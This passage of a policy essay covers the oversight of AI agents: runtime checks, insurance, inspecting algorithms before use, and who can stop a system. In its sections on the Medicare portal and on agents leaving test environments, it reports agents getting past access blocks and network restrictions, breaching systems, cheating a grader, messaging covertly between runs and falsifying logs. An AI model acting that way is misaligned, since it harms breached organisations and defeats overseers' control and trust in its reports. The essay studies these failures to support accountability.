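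Koch warns that these checks make mistakes. In one study Koch cites, a tool called ToolSafe checked each step and reduced harmful actions by an average of 65% when the agent was under attack, leaving about a third of them. Checks also work better when the agent has little access. An agent that can reach only the purchasing system needs far fewer rules than one that can reach the whole company network.

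### Harm that nobody can repair, and harm that nobody foresaw

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a problem, challenge a decision and prevent or limit an action while that can still change the outcome. They argue that if nobody can reverse the consequences, control has to come before them, and that a record of who was responsible doesn't help when a system acts faster than a person can respond. They treat the decision to let such a system run as itself irreversible. Two people should approve it beforehand, or nobody should make it. A similar rule already applies on the North American grid, where a reliability coordinator must approve a remedial action scheme before its owner puts it into service.

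The size of the harm matters too because, as Shavell argued, a firm cannot pay more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by an employee of an AI underwriting company, proposes compulsory insurance for the catastrophic risks of the most advanced AI, provided by a specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own jointly. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers and refuse the careless ones, so liability would lead to checks before any harm occurs. This depends on the insurer checking well, and insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business.

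*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* calls for a reliable way to compensate victims, since no rule can foresee every failure. Its models include the funds that compensate people injured by vaccines and the international rules on nuclear accidents, which combine insurance with government money. Victims of an AI failure could then receive payment without having to prove which of several companies was at fault. That would help the customers in a cascade, where fault is hard to establish. But the paper also acknowledges that the worst harms could exceed what any single country can remedy, and a compensation fund would not be enough for those.

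The possibility of unforeseen failures is a stronger argument against rules that list forbidden conduct than against limits on consequences. The 50 MW device in the substation works no matter why the AI system fails, and an effective $2 million limit would have stopped Knight's router even if nobody knew that Power Peg still existed. Somebody still has to choose the right quantity to limit, since Malik's shield would miss a dangerous rise in voltage, but that takes much less foresight than predicting every way a machine can fail.

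### Inspecting the algorithm before it is used

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) adds a stage between writing the rules and judging the results. Once a company has trained an algorithm, a regulator can examine its complete decision rule before it makes any real decisions. Regulators can't do this with human judgement, because nobody can write down completely how a loan officer will treat the next applicant.

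Their example is a lender that chooses between a risky lending rule and a cautious one. The risky rule always earns the lender more. The regulator prefers it in good times, when more people can borrow safely, and the cautious rule in bad times. Good and bad times are equally likely overall. In a quarter of cases, the training data show for certain that times will be bad. In the rest, good times have a two-thirds chance. The numbers below are average scores in their model, and c is the cost of an inspection.

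| Approach | What the lender does | Lender's profit | Benefit to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Always uses the risky rule | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty whenever a bad outcome occurs | Always uses the cautious rule | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection of every algorithm before use | Uses the rule that suits the data | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Inspection of the algorithm only after a bad outcome | Uses the rule that suits the data | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

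The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious, because the lender can incur it through bad luck as well as bad decisions. Even with promising data, the risky rule has a one-in-three chance of ending in the penalty. A milder penalty that wiped out the profit would work in this example. It might fail if bad times were never certain, since the lender could then take the risk in the hope of good ones.

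Inspection after a bad outcome produces the same behaviour as inspection beforehand, at a quarter of the cost. Gillis and colleagues conclude that a regulator who steps in late should examine the decision rule as well as the damage. NERC's reviewers do this when they compare a relay's settings with the standard after a trip. But the approach is cheapest where society can tolerate the bad outcome that triggers the inspection, which is true of a defaulted loan but not of a regional blackout. It also assumes that the lender understands its own algorithm. The owners of Snowtown 2 did not know their turbines' settings, so the threat of an inspection could not have led them to choose better ones.

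A regulator may also be unable to understand the algorithm it inspects. Gillis and colleagues expect it to rely on simplified descriptions, such as a list of the inputs that matter most, or on how the algorithm responds to chosen test cases. A description has to preserve the difference that matters, so in their example a summary that groups the risky and cautious rules together because both are precise would be useless.

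Test cases seem the more promising method for a trained grid controller. An examiner could run it through recorded disturbances, including the six voltage dips of 2016 and the rise in voltage in Spain, as well as invented ones. An agent built on a language model is harder to inspect. It may take different steps each time, so passing a test once does not show what it will do next, and Kaptein and colleagues conclude that it has no single behaviour to verify. An examiner can still check what the agent has permission to access.

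### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an internal model on questions about public spending on medicine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the website repeatedly blocked the agent, but it found ways round the blocks.

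| Date | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent gains access |
| 11 August | 54 | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing its models' behaviour |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 15 September | 89 | Services Australia tells the national cybersecurity agency |
| 24 September | 98 | The government makes the breach public |

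The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the files the agent saw held aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking.

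Koch's test suggests that a runtime check could have stopped this, because OpenAI could observe the agent's requests and could have stopped a test with little loss. A list of approved websites might have included the portal, since it is open to the public. But a rule that the agent must stop and ask after a site refuses it several times would have been definite and more likely to work.

Review afterwards was slow at every stage. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the leak and another 30 to tell anyone, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. The AI Act allows 15 days to report a serious incident, half the time OpenAI took, although a leak of aggregate statistics might not count as serious under that law.

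The Australian side was slow too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's systems had not detected the intrusion and that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed delays and worries in Canberra.

A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law is suited to AI agents. Its findings will inform planned legislation on AI standards. The review may therefore lead to a control in advance, as the 2003 blackout led to PRC-023, even if nobody is penalised.

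### Agents that left their test environment

The Medicare breach was one of several. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) that month. The intrusion lasted days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

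Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's tests got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated a program that graded them. OpenAI wiped the message board they were using and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

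The controls in advance failed in these tests. The network restrictions were meant to be a barrier that every action had to pass through, but the agents found ways round them, a weakness Kaptein and colleagues had described in March. Somebody therefore needs to monitor whether a barrier around a capable agent is still working.

Lack of time was not the main obstacle, because these intrusions went on for days or weeks, whereas a relay trips a line before anyone can react. Each step took place at machine speed, but a person who had understood the traffic in May could have stopped the tests before July. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and did not understand what was happening, and OpenAI's engineers seem to have been in a similar position for about two months.

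Logs matter even more for agents than for relays. An engineer can replay a relay's decision with the recorded voltages and currents, but Reed and colleagues warn that a language model asked to explain a decision will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true. The agents in July falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a separate system to record what an agent did.

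Review also depends on companies disclosing what they find. Earlier in 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). When OpenAI did disclose the July events, Anthropic, a rival developer, searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No rule required Anthropic to search, whereas North American relay owners must look for the same fault at their other sites. Anthropic could search because OpenAI had described what to look for.

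### Who can stop a system

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but consider it incomplete, because an evaluator can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They point to banking, where the supervisor does not depend on the bank for payment and can order it to act. Their proposed supervisor could halt actions on a short, published list, such as letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. It would start under a contract with each company, but they expect it to need a law eventually, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from its contract.

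A supervisor like this might have helped in May if it had understood the traffic before OpenAI's own engineers did. It could not have judged each request an agent made, so it could complement runtime checks but not replace them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to state whether anyone has ever used or tested its power to stop a system. Three of the four disclose an interest, since they work on tools for reviewing decisions, but this demand is easy to meet and verify.

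They also want developers to publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A company builds up what they call review debt if it starts the next system before reviewers have dealt with the problems found in the last one. They accept that a longer review isn't always better and that companies will try to make the figures look good, so they want each company to state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step, and an outsider to confirm that it has finished them.
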